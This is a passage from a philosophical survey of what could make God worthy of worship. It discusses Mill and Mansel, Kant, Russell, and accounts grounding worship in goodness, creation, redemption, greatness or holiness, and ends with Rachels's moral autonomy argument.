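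Mill's main charge is that Mansel calls God good but means "another quality altogether" by the word. Mill answers the claim that we cannot know God as he is in himself by arguing that we do not know other people that way either, yet we still disbelieve stories about them that do not fit their character. Someone who knew George Washington only through his conduct could reject a slander against him, and Mill thinks we can reject a doctrine as unworthy of God in the same way.

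Mill then imagines learning that the ruler of the world acts on principles that the highest human morality does not sanction. If convinced of this, he says, he would bear his fate as best he could. But he would not call such a being good, and no power it had over him could compel him to worship it. If it can send him to hell for refusing, he writes, "to hell I will go". Hobbes had treated calling God good as an act of homage, but Mill treats it as a claim he will make only if it is true.

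A reviewer of the time reprinted the passage in *Mr. Mill on Sir W. Hamilton* (republished in 2016) and noted that critics of the most opposite views had all attacked Mansel on similar grounds. The theologian F. D. Maurice was another of these critics. Mill's objection is essentially the one that Leibniz had made as a believer, and it did not depend on Mill's doubts about religion.

Mansel replied the following year in *The Philosophy of the Conditioned*. He says that God's goodness is analogous to ours, rather than identical or unrelated to it, meaning that God's attributes stand to God's nature as ours stand to human nature. He points out that the word "good" already works like this among human beings. A good father and a good son have different duties, but nobody thinks the word has two unrelated meanings. He concludes that the goodness of any being depends on its nature and its role.

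Mansel also imagines a wise father who tells his young son that some of his actions may not seem good to the boy, who knows little about a father's duties but may understand later. The son, echoing Mill, answers that he will not believe any of his father's actions are good unless he can plainly see that they are. The boy is obviously being foolish, and Mansel suggests that God may differ from a human being at least as much as a father differs from a child.

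The two examples support different conclusions. The father in the story acts on principles that his son could come to share. He wants the boy to be healthy and happy, and he knows more about how to achieve it. Mill can accept this difference in knowledge, since he has no objection to a God whose goodness is like ours but far greater. A worshipper who trusts God in this way thinks there is a good reason for what happened, and that she would recognise it as good if she knew it. It is reasonable to trust someone in this way if we have other evidence of his character, as when we refuse to believe an accusation against an old friend.

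Mansel's general principle, that goodness depends on a being's nature and role, allows for a much greater difference than the one between a good father and a good son. Good fathers and good sons share qualities such as honesty and concern for each other, and we admire them for those qualities. A good wolf is good at catching sheep, and the sheep could understand this use of "good" and still have no reason to praise the wolf. If God's goodness depended on his nature in the same way, it might be perfect of its kind and still give us no reason to worship him.

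Mill had presented Mansel with the same choice: either divine goodness agrees in essence with human goodness, and we can reason from one to the other, or it does not, and we should not call it goodness. Mansel answers that the real question is whether such reasoning is infallible. He compares moral reasoning about God to making gunpowder, which is dangerous without precautions but which he does not want to ban. The warning is sensible, but in giving it Mansel accepts that we can reason from human goodness to God's, which is most of what Mill wanted. Moral objections to a doctrine therefore count as evidence against it, even if other evidence sometimes outweighs them.

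Mill also noticed that nobody says God's power might differ so much from power as we know it that God could not kill us. Mill suspected that preachers need a power that can frighten people but can make do with a goodness that nobody understands. Mansel replied indignantly that philosophers had long discussed similar puzzles about infinite power, such as whether God could undo the past. He was right, but those puzzles concern how far God's power extends, not whether it might be what we ordinarily call weakness.

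Mansel and Mill agree that a being must be good to deserve worship, and disagree only about what we mean by calling God good. Mill also assumes that a good God would care about human beings, though some philosophers now think a being could be perfect without being benevolent towards us.

### Kant and Russell on fear and force

Mansel's opponent in *Lecture VII* was Immanuel Kant, who had argued that the moral law binds all rational beings, human or not. Kant also explains why power without goodness earns no reverence. In section 28 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he discusses how people feel when they watch volcanoes, hurricanes and stormy seas from safety. He then considers the objection that believers often see God's anger in a storm, and that the only proper response may seem to be to bow down and tremble.

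Kant admits that most peoples have worshipped out of fear, but he denies that fear has any necessary connection with God's greatness. A person who is really afraid is in no state to admire anything, he says, because admiration requires calm and free judgment. He uses this to distinguish religion from superstition. The superstitious person is terrified of a stronger being and feels subject to its will, but does not esteem it. He can only flatter it and try to win its favour. Religion involves reverence and shows itself in a good life.

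The psychological part of this is doubtful, since a sailor in a storm may fear for her life and still see that the waves are magnificent. The point about esteem is more convincing. Fear does not include esteem, so making someone more afraid will never turn the fear into reverence. Geach thought that a proper fear of God was more than servile, and Kant's distinction suggests that the extra element would have to be esteem. Kant thinks we can esteem God because we recognise his will as just, and a display of strength cannot show us that.

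Bertrand Russell, an atheist, agreed that force does not deserve worship. His essay "A Free Man's Worship" (1903) opens with a story about the creation of the world, which the demon Mephistopheles tells Faust. God has grown bored with the angels' praise, which he deserves because he has given them endless joy. He decides that undeserved praise from creatures he tortures would be more amusing. So he creates human beings, who suffer, invent reasons to think he is good, and thank him. When they have become perfect in renunciation and worship, he destroys their sun, says that it was a good play, and decides to have it performed again.

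This god made everyone in the story and has complete power over them, so he seems to meet Geach's conditions. Fighting him would be useless, but he still deserves nothing from them, and even he can tell whether praise is earned.

Russell does not think that any such god exists. He thinks human beings live at the mercy of blind matter, which will eventually destroy them and everything they have made. He compares the worship of power to the worship of Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children. He says that God's answer to Job shows power and knowledge but no hint of goodness, a reading that Fox rejects. Russell asks, "Shall we worship Force, or shall we worship Goodness?" He chooses goodness, though he thinks it exists only as an ideal in our minds.

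Russell advises against fighting the universe. He thinks indignation keeps our minds fixed on the evil we resent, and that it is wiser to give up desires we cannot satisfy. He says we should submit in our desires but not in our thoughts, so a person can stop resisting and still judge what deserves respect. Russell can therefore accept everything Geach says about the folly of defying an almighty being and still refuse to worship one that is not good.

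Russell's own alternative is less persuasive. If only agents can be worshipped in the strict sense, as Bayne and Nagasawa suggest, then nobody can worship an ideal, and what Russell describes is closer to devotion to a cause. He also offers only two options, a God who exists and is evil or a God who is good but only a creation of our conscience. He leaves out a God who both exists and is good, as Leibniz and Kant believed, because he thinks the facts of the world rule out such a God. This argument concerns whether anything deserves worship and doesn't settle what would deserve it.

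### Why nobody worships saints

The difficulty for this view is that we do not worship even very good people. A nurse who spends her life caring for strangers in a dangerous slum may be far better than anyone who hears about her. They may admire, revere and try to imitate her, but hardly anyone thinks they should worship her, and she would probably be horrified if they did. Catholics pray to saints, but their theologians distinguish the honour due to saints, *dulia*, from the worship due to God alone, *latria*.

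The objection shows that goodness is not enough to make a being worthy of worship, at least in the amounts that human beings have. A defender of the view must therefore say what God has that the nurse does not. The objection does not affect the claim that a being must be good to deserve worship.

One answer is that only *perfect* goodness merits worship, and the nurse has faults and might have turned out worse. This answer is compatible with Leibniz's view that God's justice differs from ours only in degree, since a small difference in degree can matter a great deal at the top of a scale, as when a prize is given only for full marks. But suppose the nurse had no faults and could never have acquired any. She would still get tired, forget things and be unable to cure most of her patients. It would make sense to admire her more, but not to worship her, because worship honours a being as supremely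 above us, and she would be above us only in goodness.

It is natural to add wisdom and power to goodness. Leibniz defines justice as goodness combined with wisdom, because a being that wants the best for everyone must also know what the best is. He treats power as separate, but says that adding it makes what is right actually happen. Without power, a perfectly good and wise being could want the best for us but couldn't bring it about.

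Power is now part of the account again, and it could have either of two roles. Perhaps we worship God for his power, and his goodness is a condition he has to meet, as an athlete has to pass a drug test before we admire her speed. Or perhaps we worship him for his goodness, which his power makes greater by extending what it can do. The examples of the devil and the saint are not enough by themselves to decide between these views, since the devil has only power, the saint has only goodness, and neither deserves worship.

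A cruel god who rules the universe is more frightening than one who rules a single island, and worse, because his cruelty reaches more victims. Greater power makes a kind god more admirable. This fits the second account well, since power seems to magnify whatever character its owner already has. A defender of the first account can reply that cruelty cancels the merit of power, so the example does not refute him. But he then has to explain why power merits worship in itself if its merit disappears completely in bad hands.

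Even goodness, wisdom and great power together may not be enough to make a being worthy of worship. Christians traditionally believe that angels are better, wiser and stronger than any human being, but that nobody should worship them. Near the end of the Book of Revelation, John falls down to worship at the feet of the angel who has shown him his visions. The angel tells him to worship God instead, and the reason he gives is that he is a servant like John, not that he lacks goodness or power.

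## The view that creation, greatness or holiness grounds worship

The angel who refuses John's worship tells him to worship God, and an earlier scene in Revelation suggests why. Four winged creatures around God's throne call him holy, and twenty-four elders fall down before him and declare him worthy of glory and honour because he created all things. The grounds that theists most often give for worshipping God are creation, holiness and supreme greatness, which means having every excellence to the highest possible degree. Any of these would rule out the angel, who did not make the world, has limited excellence, and gets whatever holiness he has from God.

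### Creation and gratitude

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne gives the leading defence of creation as a ground for worship. Bayne and Nagasawa quote his argument, which starts from good manners. We ought to acknowledge the people we meet, and this becomes a duty when they are our benefactors. A smile or a handshake may be enough, but the way we acknowledge someone reflects what sort of individual he is and how he is related to us. A patient who runs into the surgeon who saved her life does not just nod, as she might to a neighbour. Swinburne concludes that because God made everything, including us, and keeps it in existence, worship is the only appropriate way to acknowledge him.

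If this argument works, we have a duty to worship God, not just permission. God needed immense power to make a world, but we are in his debt because he gave us something good. A god who made people in order to torment them would have shown just as much power, but they would owe him no thanks. Swinburne therefore relies on gratitude much more than Hobbes or Geach did.

Bayne and Nagasawa ask us to imagine an intelligent being that God did not create. They expect most theists to say that this being should also worship God, if it were able to. But it would not owe God its existence, so creation could not be the only ground of worship. A theist may answer that such a being is impossible, because God is the source of everything that could exist. However, some theists believe that numbers exist and that God did not create them, and they would have to explain why minds could not also exist uncreated.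 Bayne and Nagasawa add that we can ask what an uncreated being would owe God even if no such being could exist.

A defender of Swinburne could accept that the uncreated being would owe God no worship, much as Geach accepted that Prometheus could sensibly defy Zeus. This is consistent with the obligation thesis, which is only that *we* must worship God. But it implies that a being could recognise God as he is and have no duty to worship him, which many theists would find hard to accept.

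The account also assumes that God benefited us by creating us. Bayne and Nagasawa doubt this, because an act seems to benefit someone only if it leaves her better off than she would have been otherwise. If God had not created her, she would not have been worse off, since she would not have existed. They also argue that if we could benefit people by creating them, we would have reason to have as many children as possible, which most of us would find odd or even perverse. This second argument is weak. A violinist benefits strangers by playing for them, but it does not follow that she ought to play all night. Bayne and Nagasawa concede in a note that their case is not decisive. Most people think that bringing a child into a life of agony can harm it, and if existence can be a harm, it can presumably also be a benefit.

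But if existence can be a harm, it may have harmed some people. Job, for example, cursed the day of his birth. We would blame parents who deliberately had a child knowing that its life would be utterly miserable, and it is hard to see why the child should worship God for doing the same thing. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams has argued that God must make every life good on the whole, and that he could do this by giving people communion with him after death. Bayne and Nagasawa point out that this will not persuade people who doubt that there is an afterlife, or that it could make up for such a life.

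Silva (2018), in *A Conceptual Analysis of Glory*, replies that the critics need to show that some lives are not worth living, which is harder than it looks. A person in severe pain may have good enough reasons to end her life and also, because she values living, good enough reasons to continue it. Her life would then still be worth living. This probably reduces the number of lives that create a problem for Swinburne, but some remain. For example, a baby who lives for a few days in constant pain has no friendships or plans to weigh against the pain.

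Finally, Bayne and Nagasawa object that the creation account makes worship too ordinary. We depend on our parents, friends and society, but we don't think we should worship them. A theist can reply that God is the ultimate source of our being, while our parents are only one of its causes. But gratitude, even for a very special benefit, need not include awe, wonder or a sense that the benefactor is holy.

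Silva thinks a theist can answer this by considering what it is to glorify someone, which he takes to be praising them out of great respect or admiration. We owe our benefactors respect, and sometimes it would be wrong not to express it. So if God has given us lives of great value, we owe him great respect and at least occasional praise. Giving him this amounts to glorifying him, and Silva thinks it is hard to see how anyone could glorify God without worshipping him. He admits that the same reasoning may require us to worship good parents, though to a much smaller degree and less often.

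Monotheists who reserve worship for God will not welcome that result. Silva derives a duty to worship from gratitude by using "worship" in a thin sense, to mean the expression of high respect, and he thinks Swinburne meant no more by it. A debt of gratitude explains less of worship when the word is defined to include more than respect.

### Redemption and command

Some believers have also doubted that existence is a benefit. Harris (2022), in *What is the Best Jewish Account of the Grounds of Worship*, discusses a saying in the Talmud that it would have been better for a person not to have been created. Rabbi Ephraim Solomon of Luntshitz (d. 1619) used it to explain why God, at the beginning of the Ten Commandments, introduces himself as the one who brought the Israelites out of Egypt and does not mention that he created them. He said the Israelites had to worship God for the good things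 he had given them, and existence was not one of these. The medieval philosopher Saadia Gaon had held instead that existence is a kindness and that reason requires us to give thanks for it.

Crowe (2007), in *Reasons for worship*, gives a Christian version of the view that we owe God worship for rescuing us. He follows Thomas Aquinas in treating religion as a part of justice, where justice means giving others what we owe them. Christians believe that God became a human being so that human beings could share in the divine nature. Crowe argues that sharing in it is an unambiguous benefit, whether or not existence is one. The people who receive it already exist, so there is no puzzle about how it could make them better off. He quotes Lancelot Andrewes, a leading figure behind the King James Bible, who compared the crucified Christ to a magnet that attracts even hearts of iron.

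Harris thinks this account escapes the difficulties with creation. It does avoid the puzzle about existence, but it still bases worship on gratitude, and we do not worship a firefighter who carries us out of a burning house. It also leaves out the good angels, who in traditional Christian belief worship God but never sinned and so did not need redeeming. This is a problem for Crowe. On the grounds that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, he rewords Bayne and Nagasawa's statement of the obligation thesis to say that any being capable of worshipping God has a duty to do so. That includes the angels, and redemption cannot explain their duty.

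Crowe also suggests that we must worship God because he has commanded it. In Deuteronomy, Moses tells the Israelites to love God with all their heart, to fear him and to serve him, and worship expresses these attitudes. Some philosophers hold that being obligatory is the same as being commanded by God, which would make worship obligatory. For people who reject that theory, Crowe suggests that a morally perfect being always wills the best, so if God commands worship, it must be part of what is best, and we ought to promote what is best. In this version, the command is only evidence that we should worship. Something else must make worship good, and Bayne and Nagasawa had asked what that was.

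Bayne and Nagasawa replied in *The grounds of worship again* (2007) that these grounds were no more persuasive than the ones they had already rejected. Harris reports that they made two objections to grounding worship in God's command. The first is that people cannot love or admire at will, so it is odd to order them to. The second is that worship seems to the worshipper to be a response to God himself rather than to his orders.

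Harris draws on the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides to answer the first objection. A person cannot simply decide to love God, but he can decide to study and reflect, and Maimonides thought this would lead him to love God. On the second objection, Harris says that many Jews do experience at least some of their prayers as obedience to a command. He suggests that the duty is religious, like the duty to eat unleavened bread at Passover, rather than moral.

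These replies make a good case that there can be a duty to worship, but they do not show that a command could make anyone worthy of worship. The command only prompts Maimonides' student to reflect, and he comes to love God because of what he finds. Crowe's argument from what is best does not depend on God's power, because God's command counts as evidence there only if God is morally perfect. In the argument from redemption, power matters only because God needed it to save us.

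### Supreme greatness

Robert Adams, who based our duties on the commands of a loving God, thinks worship is about more than benefits. In passages that Bayne and Nagasawa quote, he calls admiration "the soul of worship" and says worshippers acknowledge God's "supreme degree of intrinsic excellence". An excellence is intrinsic if a being has it in itself, whatever it has done for others. God would be just as excellent if he had created nothing, so his greatness could give even an uncreated being a reason to worship him.

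Philosophers who follow the medieval theologian Anselm think of God as an absolutely perfect being, with every excellence to the highest possible degree. They usually include perfect goodness, knowledge and power. Bayne and Nagasawa doubt that any of these could oblige us to worship. They say that worshipping God for his power or his knowledge "seems to smack of fascism". They find it less objectionable to worship him for his goodness, but there the difficulty about saints returns. Their argument from analogy is roughly this:

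1. Some people are better, wiser or more powerful than we are, and we have no duty to worship them, even slightly.
2. If the highest degree of these excellences created a duty to worship, lower degrees would create lesser duties to worship.
3. Therefore, the highest degree of these excellences does not create a duty to worship.

Crowe replies that God's excellences are not higher degrees of ours. He quotes Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century theologian who thought that we could not comprehend God's goodness. If divine and human goodness are different properties, then the fact that we have no duty to worship good people is no evidence that we have no duty to worship God.

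As Harris explains, Bayne and Nagasawa answer this with a dilemma. If God's goodness is a completely different property from ours, it is unclear in what sense God is *better* than we are. If it is the same property in a much greater amount, the argument from analogy applies to it after all. Mill had put much the same choice to Mansel. Crowe seems to want to hold both positions. He borrows the early theologian Origen's comparison of the difference between God and finite beings to the difference between the sun and a candle flame, but the sun and the candle are both bright and hot.

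Harris suggests a way out using the philosopher Barry Miller's idea of a limit case, which is something that a series points towards but that is not a member of it. For example, regular polygons with more and more sides look more and more like a circle, but a circle is not a polygon. If God's goodness is related to human goodness in this way, it could be different in kind without being unrelated. But a limit case may lack what we valued in the series, as a circle lacks the corners that every polygon has. We would still need a reason to think that God has whatever we admire in good people.

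### Whether a duty can begin at a threshold

Gwiazda (2011), in *Worship and threshold obligations*, rejects the second step of the argument from analogy. He argues that supreme excellence could create a duty to worship even if lesser excellence creates none, because some duties begin only at a certain point. His clearest example, as Harris describes it, is a child who refuses to eat her lunch and gets hungry later. Her parent has a duty to feed her only once she is hungry enough. Gwiazda does not offer his own account of why we should worship God.

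Suppose, for illustration, that excellence could be scored from 0 to 100, and that an angel scores 40 and God 100. If the duty to worship rose in proportion to the score, and God's score created a full duty, we would owe the angel two-fifths of the worship we owe God. Since we owe the angel none, the duty cannot rise in proportion to excellence. Bayne and Nagasawa conclude that excellence does not create the duty at all. Gwiazda thinks that the duty may instead begin at a threshold. If the threshold were 99, we would have no duty to worship any being that scored below it, and only God would score above it.

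One reason Gwiazda gives to expect a switch is that worship involves awe, which he thinks beings below the threshold do not inspire. But people feel awe at mountains and storms, so awe seems to start much lower on the scale. He does not rely on awe alone, though. According to Harris, a being must pass the threshold for every required excellence, including holiness, goodness, knowledge and power. A being would therefore need enough power to qualify, but no amount of power would make up for a lack of goodness.

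Any threshold is hard to justify. Gwiazda considers a being that differs from God only in knowing one fact fewer. It might score 99.9 on the made-up scale. If the threshold is 99, we would have to worship this being as well as God. If it is 100, the whole duty depends on a single fact, which might be the number of hairs on somebody's head. Gwiazda suggests that such a being might be far below God, or not comparable with him. Only God would then be above the threshold, but we would again have to explain what makes him so different.

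In a 2012 paper, the philosopher John Danaher denies that thresholds can create duties. Harris explains that Danaher relies on the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as paying a mortgage, leaves no choice about how to fulfil it, while an imperfect duty, such as giving to charity, leaves some. Danaher thinks a threshold can only turn an imperfect duty into a perfect one. For example, a parent already has a general duty to look after her child, and when the child becomes very hungry, it turns into a duty to feed the child at once. For God's greatness to have a similar effect, we would already need some general duty to worship, and it is unclear that we have one.

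Harris agrees with Danaher about the child but finds it intuitively plausible that a duty to worship could begin from nothing. If this is even possible, the argument from analogy is no longer conclusive, which is what Gwiazda set out to show. But this does little to explain why a believer must worship God. Some taxes begin only above a certain income, but the legislature chose that figure and can explain why. Nobody has given a comparable explanation of why a duty to worship should begin where it does.

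### Worship as respect that we owe

In *Do we owe God worship?*, Burling (2018) argues that the duty to worship God comes from the same moral motives that lead us to respect one another. As Harris explains the view, we have a general duty to respect excellence, and worship is the extraordinary form of respect owed to supreme excellence. Burling can therefore agree that the lesser excellence of a saint or an angel creates a lesser duty, but hold that it is a duty of respect that falls short of worship. He can also answer Danaher, since the general duty to show respect is the imperfect duty that Danaher asked for.

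This is the most promising argument from greatness to a duty, but it depends on what "respect" means. Silva uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. The first is treating something as it deserves because we recognise what it is, as when we respect a law by obeying it. The second is having a high opinion of a person. The respect we most clearly owe people is of the first kind, and it usually does not increase with their excellence. A judge, for example, must listen to a dull witness as carefully as to a brilliant one. A high opinion should increase with excellence, but it is doubtful that we owe it to anyone, just as the visitor to Florence has no duty to admire Michelangelo's *David*.

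Burling's argument depends on a kind of respect that we owe and that increases with excellence. Such respect may exist. An orchestra that treats its finest player as a beginner wrongs her, even if it would be right to treat a beginner that way. But it wrongs her because her colleagues deny her merits in their dealings with her. Someone who has never heard her play does not wrong her by failing to praise her, and neither does someone who has heard her and says nothing. So it is plausible that we must not treat God as less than he is, but a further argument is needed to show that we must actively honour him.

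Davison (2025), in *Worship, Excellence, and Intrinsic Value*, argues for the less ambitious claim that the core of worship is a fitting response to God's excellence, which we can understand roughly as we understand fitting responses to any other excellence. In his view, these are responses to intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself and not because of what it leads to. Someone who is moved by an old tree and someone who worships God would both be responding to intrinsic value. Davison therefore has to answer the American philosopher Mark Murphy, who has argued that no creature could have such value. If Murphy were right, we could learn much less about worship from our responses to creatures.

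An account like this explains how worship can be fitting. But it doesn't show that we have a duty to worship, and it leaves open where admiration ends and worship begins.

All these accounts also have to deal with the possibility of a duplicate. If greatness grounds worship and there were two absolutely perfect beings, we ought to worship both. Bayne and Nagasawa add that the two beings would have to worship each other. They suspect that many theists would refuse to worship the duplicate, which would suggest that those theists do not worship God for his greatness. Many theists think that two such beings are impossible, and Gwiazda says that he has little idea how to reason about what we would owe an impossible being. He compares the question to asking whether, if two plus two equaled both four and five, it would be rational to trade two pairs of doughnuts for five doughnuts. Bayne and Nagasawa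 suggest that a perfect being's greatness might include being the source of everything else, which only one being could be.

### Holiness

Bayne and Nagasawa think the greatness account is most attractive if the relevant excellence is holiness. They suspect that most theists regard holiness as basic, meaning that it may require other qualities, such as moral perfection, but does not consist of them. On this account, worship is the appropriate response to holiness.

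One objection to grounding worship in holiness is that holiness is not unique to God, since believers call some people holy. Harris gives several Jewish examples, including the prophet Elisha and the martyrs, whose usual title means "holy ones". A theist can reply that these people are holy only because of their connection with God. Cuneo and Strabbing's *Wholly Good, Holy God* (2023) describes how Eastern Orthodox Christians treat icons and holy water with awe and reverence, although the holiness of these objects is derivative. God's holiness does not come from anything else, so he could still be the only proper object of worship.

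Holiness is harder to define. If it is only whatever makes worship appropriate, then saying that God deserves worship because he is holy adds little to saying that he deserves worship. Bayne and Nagasawa make a similar complaint about the view that we must worship God for no reason at all. They say this view leaves it unclear how we could find out whether to worship him. Appealing to holiness without explaining it leaves us with almost the same problem.

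The German theologian Rudolf Otto approached the question through experience. In *The Idea of the Holy* (1917), he described an encounter with something mysterious that is both terrifying and fascinating, which he called the *mysterium tremendum et fascinans*. The person feels like nothing beside it. Otto introduced the word "numinous" for this side of the holy, which he separated from moral goodness. Power is an important part of the numinous, which seems overwhelmingly mighty, but Otto did not think might was enough. He held that people who call God holy in worship also recognise a supreme value in him that makes him worthy of praise.

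Otto describes well what it is like to find something holy. But the experience cannot by itself show that its object deserves worship, since an impostor might use impressive effects to produce the same trembling and fascination.

Murphy's *Précis of Divine Holiness and Divine Action* (2023) summarises his 2021 book, which Cuneo and Strabbing call the first full-scale philosophical treatment of God's holiness. Murphy keeps Otto's combination of attraction and recoil but defines both more narrowly. The attraction is a desire for union with the holy being, and the recoil is a sense that one is unfit for that union. A being is holy if it has features that make both responses appropriate. God is holy because of his absolute perfection, which includes unlimited power, knowledge and beauty. We are unfit for union with him because our goodness is limited, as it would be even if we had never done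 wrong. Murphy compares us to a beginner who feels out of place in a seminar among far better philosophers. He argues that a holy God has reasons to keep his distance from us but may freely override them.

Yadav (2023), in *All Shall Love Me and Despair! Murphy on Divine Holiness*, reports that Murphy also thinks we should praise and worship God only for what he necessarily is. God did not have to create or save us, so on Murphy's view we should thank him for these acts and imitate his humility in performing them, but they do not make him more worthy of worship. If Murphy is right, the reasons Swinburne and Crowe give for worshipping God are good reasons only for gratitude.

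On Murphy's definition, however, holiness may not be a separate ground for worship. A holy being has features that make certain responses appropriate, and those features explain why we should worship it. In God's case the explanation is his absolute perfection, which is the greatness account again, with power as one perfection among several. And since Murphy defines holiness by the responses it makes appropriate, God's holiness alone doesn't imply that we have a duty to worship him.

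Cuneo and Strabbing argue that the definition also leaves out the responses most closely connected with worship. The elders in Revelation who fall on their faces are expressing awe and reverence, neither of which includes a desire for union. A mystic may be so struck by God that she stops thinking about herself, including whether she is fit to be with him. Cuneo and Strabbing would add awe and reverence to the definition as separate elements. This would connect holiness more closely with worship, but it would still not explain why reverence is appropriate.

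Yadav denies that the Bible supports Murphy's account. To support it, the Bible would need to describe people who long for a kind of union with God that would be good for them but feel unfit for it just because they are finite, and he finds no such case. In Exodus, God refuses to show Moses his face because no human being could see it and live, not because Moses is too lowly for something that would be good for him. Yadav adds that a difference in status does not always make closeness inappropriate. A beginner would be out of place playing a professional tennis player in a championship match, but not taking a lesson from her.

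Yadav's title comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the elf queen Galadriel imagines that if she took the ring of power, she would become so beautiful that everyone longed for her and too terrible for anyone to approach. Yadav thinks people might worship such a queen, but more out of self-interest and servility than reverence. He says the same about Murphy's God, whose love for us is a free choice that reveals nothing settled about his character. People could be glad of what such a God had done for them, as villagers are glad when a nobleman drops coins from his carriage, but they could not be grateful to him as a person unless they knew that the act showed what he was like.

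This is persuasive as a point about gratitude, but it is less clear that it counts against worship, because an attitude can be fitting even when it is painful. Yadav himself allows that we might still rightly praise such a God for his perfection while living in terror of him. It is a separate question whether a being with no settled goodwill towards us could be perfect. In *The Difference Holiness Makes*, a reply to his critics, Murphy (2023) defends his account against some of their objections and calls some of their alternatives attractive.

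### Combining what God is with what he has done

Bayne and Nagasawa think that creation and greatness cannot together ground worship if neither can do so alone. If God is already absolutely perfect, creating us adds nothing to his perfection. If creating us is part of his perfection, the greatness account already includes it.

This argument depends on the assumption that creation could matter only by making God more excellent. But it could matter because we owe God something for creating us. Operating on you doesn't make a great surgeon more skilful. Everyone has reason to admire her skill, but only her patients owe her thanks. Murphy could reply that thanks are then all they owe, since a patient who sincerely thanks her surgeon owes nothing more, even if she knows nothing about surgery and never admires the surgeon's skill.

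Swinburne's answer is that how we acknowledge a benefactor should reflect what sort of individual he is. To thank God in the tone we use to thank a neighbour for a lift would be to treat him as something he is not. If God is supremely great, perhaps the only honest way to thank him is to honour him as supremely great, which is very close to worship. On this view, we have a duty to acknowledge God because we are indebted to him, and the acknowledgment should be worship because he is so great. The view still depends on the claim that existing, or being redeemed, has benefited us.

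Jewish prayers follow roughly the same pattern. Harris points out that in the daily services worshippers tell God that song and praise are "fitting" for him, and that some prayers give his greatness and holiness as reasons for praising him. Worshippers speak of a duty mainly when they mention something he has done. In one prayer they say they must praise the Lord of all because he created the world and chose the Jewish people, and at the Passover meal they say they are obliged to thank him for the rescue from Egypt.

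Even so, someone can fulfil a duty to worship without having the attitude of worship. Harris contrasts a parent's grateful prayer after the birth of a child with an obligatory afternoon prayer that someone hurries through on a busy day. The hurried prayer may fulfil the duty, but the parent's prayer comes closer to expressing the attitude that God is supposed to merit.

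## The view that no being could be worthy of worship

Swinburne, Adams and the other defenders of worship disagree about what makes God worthy of it, but they all assume that a being could be worthy of worship. The American philosopher James Rachels argued that none could, first in *God and Human Attitudes* (1971) and later in a revised version, *God and Moral Autonomy* (1997). Both versions open with Kant's remark that it is beneath human dignity to kneel or grovel on the ground, even out of reverence for heavenly things. Kant did not object to reverence itself, which he thought belonged to true religion.

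### Worship as a role

Rachels explains worship by how a worshipper's beliefs about God shape her life and the way she sees herself. He thinks philosophers explain it badly when they describe it as silent awe before something terrifying and mysterious. The Black Death was both, but few people have wanted to worship it. Rachels compares the worshipper to an imaginary pacifist called McBlank, who goes to jail rather than fight in the Second World War and protests against every later war. McBlank knows the same facts about war as everyone else, but they change the whole pattern of his life and the way he sees himself. Similarly, the worshipper believes that an all-powerful and all-wise creator made her, cares for her and has laws for her to live by, so she tries to find out what he wants and comes to think of herself as his child, whose conduct brings him honour or dishonour.

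Rachels insists that these beliefs are about facts. Ludwig Wittgenstein, according to his pupils' notes, suggested that someone who believes in a Last Judgment and someone who does not need not be contradicting each other, because the believer is using a picture to guide his life. Rachels replies that most believers would certainly think the sceptic had contradicted them. The point matters because his argument depends on believers taking God to be a real being who can give them orders.

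Worship is something people do, so holding beliefs like these is not enough to count as worship. Rachels explains the act by comparing it to the investiture of an English prince. The prince kneels, the queen crowns him, and he swears to be her "liege man of life and limb and of earthly worship". The particular gestures are unimportant, and the queen could just as well break an egg into his palm if that were the custom. The ceremony matters because through it a man becomes a prince and accepts a prince's duties, above all complete loyalty to the queen.

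According to Rachels, a person who worships God accepts the role of God's child and subject, whether she does it by singing, dancing, counting beads or drinking wine. This role takes priority over all her others, so worship commits her to living in a certain way the rest of the time. Praise is secondary, a way of giving God the honour due to his position. Rachels would reject Bayne and Nagasawa's example of two perfect beings who worship each other, because each would have to be the other's inferior. His account does not require the object of worship to be good, or even to seem good, so a person can worship Satan in the same way, by accepting the role of Satan's servant.

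The comparison with royalty has some historical basis. Adams (2025) notes in *Monotheism, Worship, and the Good* that the English word "worship" originally meant high rank, or the honour that went with it, and took on its religious meaning only later. People have often pictured their relation to gods as like their relation to chieftains and kings, but Adams thinks parts of this picture do not suit the God of monotheism. Human rulers insist on deference because their subjects might kill them, and God has no such worry. Adams considers what happens at the cathedral he attends in New Jersey, where people listen to readings, share bread and wine, and shake hands, and suggests that the central purpose of worship is communion with God, or simply relating well to him. It is not obvious that such communion requires anything like a prince's oath.

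Rachels's word "child" also fits poorly with the oath. Kazez (2011), in *Is Worship Morally Wrong?*, answers a later version of the argument by pointing out that believers call God their father, not their master. A good father wants his children to grow up and think for themselves. The argument depends on the worshipper being God's subject, and calling her a child makes that subjection sound gentler than it is.

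### From the role to obedience

People can act against their roles. A prince does so if he puts his own interests above the queen's. According to Rachels, a worshipper does so by setting his own judgment and will against God's, as Abraham would have done if he had refused to sacrifice Isaac.

Geach argued that it is insane to defy God because nobody could succeed. Rachels thinks the worshipper's commitment to obey is a matter of logic as well as prudence. Like Moser and Burling, he treats "God" as a title. Anyone who recognises a being as God accepts that it has an unlimited claim on her allegiance, much as recognising a man as her king means accepting that he has some claim. She can still judge or defy the being, but then she no longer regards it as God.

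Rachels says we could admit that an all-powerful, all-wise being exists and still ask whether it has an unlimited claim on our obedience. Hobbes, by contrast, thought that irresistible power gave its holder the right to rule.

However, he moves rather quickly from supreme authority to unlimited authority. A country's highest court outranks all its other courts, but it still has no authority to give certain orders. A believer could likewise hold that nobody outranks God without agreeing in advance to do whatever God commands.

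### The moral autonomy argument

Rachels thinks that no moral agent could accept an unlimited claim on her obedience. He relies on the idea, which he traces from Plato to Kant, that a moral agent directs herself. Legislators make laws and societies enforce customs, but on this view each person imposes moral rules on herself, and the penalty for breaking them is self-contempt. A virtuous person has integrity, meaning that she acts on principles she can sincerely approve of on reflection.

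Such a person can take advice. She can even follow it blindly on occasion, if she lacks the knowledge, experience or time to form a reasonable judgment of her own. A new nurse in an emergency may do exactly what a senior doctor tells her without knowing why, because she judges, with good reason, that he knows better. But Rachels thinks that she would stop being a moral agent if she decided to obey the doctor for the rest of her life, even when she could see that his orders were wrong. The same would be true if she decided to obey the law, the customs of her society or God in this way.

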